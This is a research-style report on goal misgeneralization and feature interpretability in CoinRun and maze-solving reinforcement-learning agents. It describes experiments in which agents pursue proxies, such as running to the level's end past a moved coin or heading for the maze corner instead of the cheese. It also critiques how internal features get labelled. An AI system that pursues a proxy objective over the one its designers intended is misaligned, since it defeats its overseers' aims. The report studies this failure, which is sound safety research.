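# Goal-relevant features inside maze-solving and CoinRun reinforcement learning agents

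## The games, the networks and what a goal label claims

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and reward. The network acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Researchers call the resulting system an agent. Since 2020, several groups have examined small agents that play simple games, looking for features, which are internal numbers (or combinations of numbers) that rise and fall with something recognisable on the screen. They gave these features names such as "coin", "buzzsaw" and "cheese location". A goal label is a name of this kind, either for what an agent pursues or for what a feature stands for.

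A label can describe a feature accurately and still mislead readers about the agent's goal. One network, trained in 2020 to play a game called CoinRun, has a feature that responds strongly to coins. This doesn't show that the agent is after the coin, even though collecting it is the only thing in CoinRun that earns a reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right-hand end, and when researchers moved it elsewhere, the network generally ran past it and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in CoinRun agents they had trained themselves.

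### The two games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left and must get past chasms, stationary saws and pacing enemies, all of them deadly, to reach the coin. A level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps; a very good player needs between 50 and 500. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so the agent gets none for moving right.

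At each step the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on its character and covering only part of the level, so the coin comes into view late. Coins never appear in the left half of a training image, because the coin is to the character's right. The original game also paints two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical velocity. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, removed those squares when they added CoinRun to Procgen, a suite of 16 games, which made CoinRun significantly harder. The 2020 network plays the original version, while the agents of Langosco and colleagues play the Procgen version.

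The maze game also comes from Procgen. The player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right and earns a reward for reaching the only piece of cheese. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method, generates the maze. It starts with every cell walled off and removes walls at random, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected. This leaves no loops or closed-off areas, so exactly one path connects any two squares without doubling back. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the image shows the whole maze, including the cheese, from the first step.

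The single path makes the agent's choices easy to interpret. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "decision square" for the place where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. The agent makes the same moves up to that square whichever of the two it is heading for, and its next move shows which one it is. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so they can't be used to tell which of the two the agent is heading for.

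### Why it matters that a program builds the levels

Both games use procedural generation, in which a program generates each level from a random seed. An agent that keeps playing the same few levels can memorise them. Cobbe and colleagues measured this in CoinRun. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones, while agents trained on 16,000 levels completed about 98% of both. In their own maze game, the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. An agent that has memorised its levels doesn't have to recognise a coin or a piece of cheese, so it may have no "coin" feature for researchers to find.

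Generated levels vary only in the ways the program allows. CoinRun's platforms, obstacles and backgrounds change from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. Over 100,000 training levels, "get to the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" require the same run and earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm.

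### Training, and the two outputs of the network

The CoinRun and maze agents all learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeatedly runs the current network in the game for a while, then uses the record of that play to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The adjustments make actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and less probable if they turned out worse.

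This procedure needs two outputs from the network, a policy and a value function. The policy gives a probability for each available action, and the agent picks its action at random according to those probabilities. For a given CoinRun image, the policy might give 0.7 to "right", 0.2 to "jump right" and the remainder to the other actions. A network that outputs a policy is called a policy network. The value function estimates future reward as a single number, in which a reward counts for slightly less with every step of delay. At the usual discount of 0.999 per step, a 10-point coin 100 steps away counts for about 9.05 points.

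The value function supplies the "expected" in "better than expected". In its simplest form the comparison is

advantage = reward now + 0.999 × value of the next state − value of the current state.

Suppose a jump over a saw earns no reward but raises the value estimate from 9.0 to 9.5. The advantage is then 0.999 × 9.5 − 9.0, or about 0.49, so PPO raises the probability of jumping in that situation. In practice, PPO combines such differences over many steps. It also limits how much one round of updates can change the probability. With the usual limit of 20%, PPO stops reinforcing an action that started at a probability of 0.30 once it passes 0.36.

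In this design, the value function does not choose actions, so deleting it after training would not change how the agent plays. But the policy and the value function in these agents share convolutional layers, and a feature in those layers might affect the value estimate, the choice of action, or both. Showing that a "coin" feature raises the value estimate therefore does not show that it affects where the agent goes. The network also does not receive reward as an input. Reward changes the weights during training and has no further effect once the agent stops learning.

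### Channels and activations

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the results. For a given observation, each of these sums is an activation, and the full grid of activations from one filter is a channel. For instance, a filter with large weights for yellow at its centre would give high activations over a coin and low ones over a grey wall. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier layers, so they can respond to combinations such as a yellow disc next to a wall.

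Mini and colleagues examined a part of the maze network that has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations per image. The grids keep the layout of the picture, so an activation near the top right of a channel mainly reflects what is near the top right of the maze. Each activation corresponds to an area roughly one and a half maze squares wide. A person can therefore read a channel as a blurry map and notice that its bright spot moves when the cheese moves.

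### The agents

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of trained networks.

| | CoinRun network of 2020 | CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues | Maze networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Original CoinRun, with velocity squares | Procgen CoinRun | Procgen maze, modified |
| Network | 5 convolutional layers, then 3 dense layers | Deep convolutional network, same design as the maze networks | 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters |
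| Training | About 2 billion time steps | 200 million time steps, 100,000 levels | 200 million time steps, 100,000 levels |
| Goal object in training | Coin at the far right | Coin at the far right | Cheese within the top-right n × n squares, n = 1 to 15 |

The researchers who built the 2020 network deliberately used few convolutional layers, hoping to make its features easier to interpret. The maze networks were not simplified in this way. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen of them, one for each value of n, and Mini and colleagues later analysed them, concentrating on the one with n = 5. During that network's training, the cheese appeared only within a block of 25 squares, out of 625 in the largest mazes. Cheese anywhere outside the block is out of distribution, meaning that it did not occur in training. Another agent, which has several targets, plays Heist, a third Procgen game, in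 which the player needs coloured keys to reach a gem.

### Three things that go by the name of "the goal"

Writers on these agents use the word "goal" for at least three different things, often within a few lines of each other.

One meaning of "goal" is the event that earns the reward, such as touching the coin or reaching the cheese. The game's designers specify this event, so there is no doubt about what it is.

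"Goal" can also mean the place or object that the agent's behaviour is directed towards. An observer has to infer this, and it may differ from the rewarded event. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers chose the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to maximise its behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent scores poorly in new conditions because it still acts competently but pursues something other than the intended goal. Falling into the first chasm on an unfamiliar level is instead a failure of capability.

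They also define misgeneralization formally, using two probabilities for the path an agent follows. The first, p_agt, is the probability that an agent pursuing a given reward function would take that path, averaged over many possible reward functions. The second, p_dev, is the corresponding average over "devices", fixed rules that turn an observation into an action without regard to any goal. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. They tested this on simulated paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The calculated probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths was 0.9999 for those that kept heading to the goal's old position and 0.07 for those that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route.

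That result is clear, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it requires a list of candidate goals in advance. In CoinRun and the mazes, the behavioural objective is a hypothesis that fits what the agent does, and more than one may fit. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would look much like heading right, and they needed further experiments to choose between the two explanations.

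Behaviour can still support quite precise statements. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a particular shape and colour, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used these choices to give every object a score. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object of a held-out pair an agent would reach more often, even though the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training. These results come from behaviour alone, so they don't show what inside the network produces the preference.

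The remaining sense of "goal" is something represented inside the network, such as a channel whose activations follow the cheese. Mini and colleagues use the word in all of these senses. When they describe channels that track "the location of the goal", the goal is the cheese, a rewarded object. When they conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, the goals are destinations of behaviour, one of which is the top-right corner. Their "goal representations" are activations. This usage is natural enough, but it makes it easy to confuse "this channel tracks the cheese" with "this channel is the agent's goal of getting cheese", which needs additional evidence.

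### What to ask of a labelled feature

Calling a feature "coin" or "cheese" makes several claims at once, and it helps to take them separately:

1. Does the feature respond where the labelled object is?
2. Does it still do so when the object is in an unusual place?
3. Does the agent's behaviour depend on the feature in the way the label predicts?

These headings are this report's own. The studies do not organise their experiments under them, and some experiments bear on more than one.

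A researcher can begin on question 1 by collecting images that produce high activations and checking what they have in common. For a feature labelled "coin", the researcher has to check both whether it responds to every coin and whether it responds to anything else. If it does respond to other things, the label covers only part of what it detects.

Testing on ordinary levels cannot answer question 2. If the coin is always beside the wall at the end of the level, features that detect coins, coins beside walls, or the end wall will all be active at the same moments. Moving the coin away from the wall makes it possible to tell them apart. For the maze network with n = 5, the equivalent test is to put the cheese outside its 25 squares.

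Answering question 3 requires an intervention, because a feature can track an object without the policy using it. Researchers remove the feature, replace its activations with those from another image, or set them by hand, and then observe the agent's behavior. The label has to predict the specific change. Removing a "buzzsaw" feature, for example, should cause more deaths by buzzsaw without changing how the agent handles enemies. If the agent just plays worse overall, the feature mattered, but the result doesn't support the label.

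The agent that runs past the coin could be failing at either of the last two points. Its coin feature may stop responding when the coin is away from the end wall, or it may respond as it did in training but have little or no effect on which way the character runs. The character's path looks the same in both cases.

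## What the agents pursue when the coin or cheese is moved

Langosco and colleagues released their moved-coin experiments in 2021 and published them after peer review in 2022, along with similar tests on maze agents. Other groups have since repeated some of the tests with different controls, and the simple labels "goes right", "goes to the corner" and "goes by colour" have each needed some correction.

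### A coin in a random place

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot, the agents mostly ran on to the end of the level. How well this supports the label "goes right" depends on how often the agents picked up the coin anyway, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them.

A CoinRun agent can often reach a moved coin without pursuing it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that ignored the image and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, so a success rate near 60% doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin.

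The simple program is a crude baseline, though, because it dies in places where a trained agent survives. Langosco and colleagues used a better one, measuring how often an agent would capture an invisible coin. This gives the rate for a skilful agent that ignores coins completely. Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts. So these agents largely ignored the coin, but seeing it seems to have had some effect on where they went.

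Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right, although the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall. This is strong evidence against describing the behaviour as "goes to the wall".

They also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. They measured how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it reached the end without the coin on levels where the coin was placed randomly. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced how often agents finished without the coin, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further.

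Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the basic result and then changed the training levels in a different way, letting the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents trained like this collected coins placed anywhere, including in parts of the level where they had never seen one. For both groups, it was enough to include some training levels in which running to the end did not also mean reaching the coin, without showing the agent every possible coin position.

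### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They next trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

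Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner is an unreliable guide for all but the smallest region. If the cheese can be on any free square of a 5 × 5 block, it is usually not in the corner square. The result also differs from CoinRun, where a 20% strip was enough to make the agents robust. A 5-square block likewise spans 20% of the width of the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide. One possible reason for the difference, which neither group tested, is that the mistake does less harm in the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up a few steps from the cheese and can find it from there, so the habit does very little harm during training. A CoinRun character that runs to the end of the level has to turn back for a coin it has missed.

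Langosco and colleagues adapted the game Keys and Chests from Heist. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, so the researchers describe its behavioural objective as collecting keys and sometimes visiting chests.

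Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, confirmed that standard training produces corner-seeking in cheese mazes, and proposed concentrating training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese falls furthest short when the cheese is far from the corner, so the method keeps producing such mazes until the agent stops ignoring it. In their experiments this worked better than standard training, though not in every case. They also proved that if training can stop at any policy within a small margin of the best attainable score, it can stop at one that pursues the wrong goal when the share of levels penalising that goal is no larger than the margin. So although 2% was enough in that CoinRun training run, a game in which training is less precise might need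 a larger share.

### When the n = 5 agent goes to the cheese

The maze agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 block goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini and colleagues asked whether features of the maze predict which it will do. If they do, the agent's choice depends on the situation and isn't just chance.

The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and let the agent play each one once. They discarded mazes without a decision square and, to study behaviour out of distribution, those with the cheese inside the 5 × 5 block. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs. Always predicting "cheese" would be right equally often, so this is the baseline for other predictions to beat.

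Mini and colleagues then measured 11 features of each maze. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the corner square and the 5 × 5 block), measured both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left of the grid. Six of the features, each used alone, predicted the agent's choice with more than 71.4% accuracy, and all six were distances from the cheese. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help predict the choice.

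Their main analysis uses three of the six distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

In a maze, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese can be much shorter than the path between them. Cheese on the other side of a wall is two squares away in a straight line, but the path to it may take 30 steps.

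Logistic regression turns these distances into a prediction. If p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (cheese to corner) + b₂ × (steps to cheese) + b₃ × (straight line to cheese).

The fitting procedure chooses the four coefficients that best match the predicted probabilities to the recorded runs, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features towards zero. All three distance coefficients came out negative, which means that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grows. Mini and colleagues fitted the model on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the other 20%. Over ten such splits, it was right 82.4% of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese".

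#### How far to trust the three distances

The distances are strongly correlated. Cheese that is close to the corner square is also close to the 5 × 5 block, and cheese a few steps from the decision square is usually close to it in a straight line too. When features are correlated like this (multicollinearity), a regression can shift weight from one to another with hardly any change in its predictions, which makes the individual coefficients hard to interpret.

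Mini and colleagues used variance inflation factors to measure how strongly the features were correlated. A feature's factor is how many times larger the variance of its coefficient is than it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with the others. They treat values above 4 as a warning, and all six distances exceeded 4. Four had factors between 5 and 8, while the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the block each had a factor of about 108. A factor of 108 means that the other features account for about 99% of the feature's variation.

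They therefore checked whether each coefficient kept its sign, first by fitting all six distances on 2,000 random splits of the data and then by fitting 200 random subsets of the six. They report that the coefficients of the three distances listed above never changed sign and that the other three did. The published coefficients don't entirely agree with this. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a coefficient of +0.523 in the regression on all six distances and −0.516 in the regression on three. Unless one of those is a misprint, the sign of this coefficient depends on which other distances are in the regression.

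Dropping one distance at a time gives another indication of how much each contributes.

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner clearly matters most for prediction. There is much weaker evidence that the other two distances have separate effects. Each can largely replace the other, and using both (75.9%) predicts no better than using the straight-line distance alone (76.1%).

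Mini and colleagues say they are strongly confident that the number of steps influences the agent, but they are more cautious about straight-line distance. Their evidence for the number of steps also includes a pair of mazes in which both straight-line distances are the same but one has a longer path to the cheese. The agent is far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. This comparison is closer to an experiment than the regression is, but it is a single example.

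Mini and colleagues also warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients, which they call "contingent and unreliable metrics". They put more trust in the signs and their stability. The coefficients of −1.405 for distance to the corner and −0.577 for steps therefore don't show that the agent gives the corner two and a half times as much weight as steps.

A smaller analysis of the other maze agents, with about 550 mazes for each, supports some of these findings. All thirteen agents from n = 3 to n = 15 were less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther from the corner or more steps away. The effect of the cheese's straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent, with a coefficient that was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one.

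#### A disputed predictor

When the early results came out, one reader questioned the largest effect, which was the effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that detects cheese should detect it equally well anywhere. The reader suggested that the distance might be a proxy for some other relationship that a linear model could not express.

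The researchers replied that the relationship was not an artefact, though they didn't claim that the network computes this exact distance. They plotted the agent's success rate against the position of the cheese relative to the corner, over 10,000 mazes with a decision square. Success was perfect inside the 5 × 5 block and fell, though not linearly, as the cheese moved away from it. They also pointed out that if sharing filters across positions meant that position could not matter, as the objection implied, the agent could not have learned to go to the top right.

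The reply is convincing about what the network can do. Its convolutional layers feed into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position, so the network can treat the same cheese signal differently in different places. But the plots don't show that the distance to the corner causes the choice, as the researchers acknowledged. Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, so distance and maze size are correlated, and an agent might do worse in large mazes for other reasons.

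#### Neither label fits

The agents trained with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region, so "goes to the corner" is a fair description of them. Neither "goes to the corner" nor "goes to the cheese" describes the n = 5 agent well. In the runs where it had to choose, it left the route to the corner and reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and failed to reach the cheese in the rest.

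The agent tends to go towards the top right, and it turns aside to get the cheese more often when the cheese is a few steps away and close to the top-right corner. The description "goes to the cheese or the corner" is approximate, because in some mazes the agent reaches neither. When it heads for the top right, it may stop short of the corner.

### Colour against shape

In the coin and cheese tests, agents chose between an object and a place, but Langosco and colleagues also ran a test with two objects. In the 2021 version, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem at a random place in the maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. In the 2022 version, they trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the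 way. In both versions, the agent appeared to pursue the rewarded object's colour and disregard its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the test that used the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. When they checked 100 levels, the shrinking had erased the line in about half, but the gem in only about 20%. So in many trials the agent may have seen only one of the two objects.

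The researchers built a cleaner version of the original test, with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and shapes that remained visible after shrinking. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original test. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line.

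Their explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green grids and a low value in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking at the red grid alone or the green grid alone. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks like the yellow line it trained on, while a red line doesn't show up. If it uses the red grid, the reverse is true. Nothing in training favours one of these two grids over the other, so which one the agent uses can change with the random seed.

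To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. About half preferred each. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The relationship accounts for about 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape seems to have influenced its preferences.

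The explanation does not easily account for another result. Agents trained on a red line against black can use only the red grid, and both a yellow line and a red gem appear in it. An agent that had learned anything about shape should choose the line. About half of the agents chose the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why.

### One score per object

Brown and Young studied agents' preferences between objects on a larger scale and found that shape mattered more than colour. Their mazes were 8 × 8 squares, which the agents saw as 128 × 128 pixel images. The rewarded object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then on another.

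They tested the 108 agents on every pair that can be made from 24 objects, which included a new colour (green) and two new shapes. That makes 276 test environments, and each agent played 100 episodes in each. Brown and Young then gave each object a score, separately for every agent, such that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, then A scores two points more than C, and the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. The scores cannot represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the predictions would fail for such an agent.

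Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, holding out a different quarter each time until they had predicted every pair. The scores correctly identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This measure counts only which object was chosen more often, so a high percentage doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were accurate.

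To compare features, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given shape or colour. In agents trained on a single object, shape generally had more influence than colour on what they pursued. The cross had the most influence and black the least, so the size of the effect depends on the specific shape and colour.

When agents trained on one object and then another, features of the first object kept some of their value, even if the second object did not share them. A feature that both objects shared became stronger and limited the influence of the others. Reversing the order of training could significantly change an agent's final preferences, so labeling an agent only by the last object it trained on would leave out these effects.

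#### Why colour won in one test and shape in the other

One obvious difference is the size of the objects. In the test by Langosco and colleagues, an object that survived shrinking was one to four coloured pixels, hardly enough to have a shape. An object in Brown and Young's mazes can be up to about 16 pixels across. But size can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in simplified mazes where the shapes were clearly visible.

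The choice of colours probably also matters. The yellow gem matches the yellow training line in both the red and green grids, while the red line matches it in only one, so the comparison favoured colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one of these agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The gem had exactly the same colour as the training line, but the yellow line had the same shape and appeared in two of the three grids.

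The experiments differ in other ways too. A diagonal line and a gem may be harder to tell apart than a cross and a ring, and the standard Procgen mazes have textured backgrounds that make some colours stand out more than others. Langosco and colleagues tested one pair of objects, while Brown and Young averaged over many. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two set-ups, so how much each contributes is unknown. "Goes by colour" described a particular agent's response to a particular pair of objects and doesn't hold for maze agents in general.

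### What the choices leave open

Behavioural tests can rule out descriptions of what an agent does. Moving the coin rules out "always goes to the coin" for the standard CoinRun agents, and the 71.4% figure rules out "always goes to the corner" for the n = 5 maze agent. These tests are much less useful for showing how a network produces the behaviour they observe.

Several different computations could explain why the n = 5 agent reaches the cheese more often when the cheese is nearby and close to the corner. The network could contain two separate mechanisms, one favouring moves towards visible cheese and one favouring moves towards the top right, with the stronger one deciding at each junction. It could instead compute a single destination from where it sees the cheese and where cheese usually was in training. Or it might not represent a destination at all, and only follow local rules such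 as "take the branch that leads up or right, unless there is something yellow close by". Each of these could produce the same choices and the same regression coefficients in all 5,239 runs.

The effect of distance is just as ambiguous. Mini and colleagues suggest that nearby cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. But the agent might instead fail to pursue distant cheese because its network detects cheese poorly outside the region where it usually appears. The agent's path would look the same either way, but its activations could show whether the network still responds to the cheese when the agent walks away from it.

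## Reading object features in the CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked in the CoinRun network for features that detect objects. They first tried a technique that works well on image classifiers, but it failed. They then searched recordings of the agent's play for images that strongly activated each feature. To find out which features mattered, they used attribution, which divides a network's output among the internal activations that produced it.

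Nearly all their results concern the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which they call layer 2b and which has 32 channels. They found the other layers much harder to interpret. The earlier ones seemed to respond mostly to memorised arrangements of colour, and the later ones to mixtures of several objects. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seems to have helped, because the features that detect objects ended up together in layer 2b rather than spread across several layers.

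Each activation in this layer can be affected by only a 24 by 24 pixel patch of the 64 by 64 image. The patch size follows from the filter sizes and the pooling step, which halves the width and height of the grid. A coin is much smaller than the patch, so an activation that responds to a coin can also depend on the wall beside it.

### Images made by following the gradient

The technique that failed is gradient-based feature visualization, which the article *Feature Visualization* describes for image classifiers. It creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit of the network, in four steps:

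1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat from step 2.

This technique often produces recognisable textures or parts of objects when applied to a classifier trained on photographs. A feature that detects coins should ideally produce something like a coin. For the CoinRun network, the technique produced only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer, where the images were about as informative as those from a photograph classifier.

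Hilton and colleagues tried several remedies, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They shifted the image at random between steps, by various amounts, to favour patterns that survive small movements. Because the clouds tended towards extreme colours such as pure red or white, they added a penalty for those colours, which shrank the extreme patches but did not otherwise help. They changed what the procedure maximised, for example to match a real image's pattern of activations. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with computer-generated characters and objects, added noise to the images, and briefly tried training on images altered to mislead the network.

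Their explanation is that CoinRun requires so little visual ability that an agent can play well by picking out small configurations of pixels. If, for instance, a yellow pixel next to a brown one occurs in the game only at the edge of a coin, a filter that detects this pair works as a coin detector in every level without detecting the coin's shape. The gradient procedure searches all possible images, most of which look nothing like CoinRun, so it can find countless smears of colour that activate the same filter.

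The explanation fits the results, but the retraining experiment complicates it. The visualizations stayed just as poor with more varied graphics, which should have made such shortcuts less reliable. Hilton and colleagues suggest that visual variety may matter only relative to what the task demands. If a few pixel configurations were still enough to solve the altered game, training would not have pushed the network to learn richer features.

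The researchers may not have lost much by going without these images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, a 2021 study of image classifiers, tested whether visualizations help people judge what affects a unit's activation. People were right 60% of the time with no visualization, 67% with gradient-made images, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as real images from the dataset.

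### Images taken from the agent's play

Hilton and colleagues also used real images, sampling a few thousand observations from the agent's play, spaced well apart to avoid near-duplicates. They recorded the activations of layer 2b for each observation, then used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to look for combinations of channels that tend to be active together.

NMF starts from a table of numbers. Here each row is one position in one observation, and each column is one of the 32 channels. A few thousand observations with about a thousand positions each give several million rows. NMF approximates this table X as a product of two smaller ones,

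X ≈ W × H,

in which no entry may be negative. Each row of H is an NMF direction, a list of 32 weights that says how much of each channel belongs to the combination. Each row of W says how much of every direction is present at one position of one observation.

For example, suppose there are three channels, and three positions have the activations (6, 0, 2), (0, 5, 0) and (3, 5, 1). Two directions, (3, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), account for all of them. The first position contains 2 units of (3, 0, 1), the second contains 5 units of (0, 1, 0), and the third contains 1 unit of (3, 0, 1) and 5 of (0, 1, 0). Because the directions and their amounts can't be negative, directions can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret as parts of a scene. In the CoinRun network, most of the directions were close to single channels.

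The factorization ignores where in the image a row came from. It also doesn't assign meanings to the directions, so a person has to interpret them. For each direction, the researchers selected the observations and positions where it was strongest, limiting how many could come from the same position. They then cut out the image patch around each one and wrote down what the patches had in common.

They did this for sixteen directions. Some labels are simple, such as "Coin", "Buzzsaw obstacle", "Step" and "Long left-facing wall". Four contain an "or", such as "Agent or enemy moving right" and "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one, "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?", ends in a question mark. Most of the labels describe walls, platforms, boxes and the edges of the screen, and only one refers to the coin.

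#### What the strongest examples leave out

The patches show only the cases where a direction is most active, which can mislead the person labeling it. Hilton made this point in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco. All the patches for "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" include a buzzsaw, but the feature is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw near them.

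A feature's strongest examples can mislead people about what it mainly detects. If a feature adds 1.0 for the edge of a platform and 0.2 for a buzzsaw, it reaches its maximum of 1.2 only when both are present. Its strongest examples will then all contain a buzzsaw, even though it mainly detects platforms. Someone who saw only those examples might well label it "buzzsaw". A feature whose strongest examples all contain coins could be mislabeled in the same way.

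A more demanding check would count successes and errors over all activations, strong and weak. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that occur where the labelled object is, and *recall* is the share of those objects that activate the feature. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both measures on an agent that plays a game with shapes and buckets. It keeps only the features whose precision for a concept, such as the shape the agent has selected, passes a threshold. It then measures how many of the decisions involving that concept activate at least one of these features. The labels in *Understanding RL Vision* are based on a person's reading of the patches and are given without precision or recall figures.

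#### The coin feature and the velocity square

The velocity squares are always in the top left corner, so a feature could detect them there and something unrelated elsewhere. Hilton and colleagues therefore refined the method by finding, for each position, the observation that activated the feature most strongly there. They arranged the resulting patches in a grid to map what the feature responds to in each part of the screen.

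The map for the coin feature shows coins on the right-hand side and hardly any response in most of the left half, where coins never appear. But in the top left corner, the feature responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when it is white, which means the character is moving right at full speed.

The network's later dense layers, like the fully connected layer of the maze network, can still treat a signal from the corner as speed and the same signal from the right as a coin. But "coin" is an incomplete description of the feature. An experiment that removes the feature everywhere in the image would remove information about both speed and coins, so if the agent then ran differently, the loss of coin information would not be the only possible reason.

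### How integrated gradients divide up the value estimate

The examples that activate a feature most strongly don't show whether the network uses it. Hilton and colleagues used attribution to estimate how much each activation in layer 2b contributes to an output, usually the value function. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value function in effect estimates the probability that the agent will complete the level, with a small discount for delay. The researchers therefore report it as a percentage.

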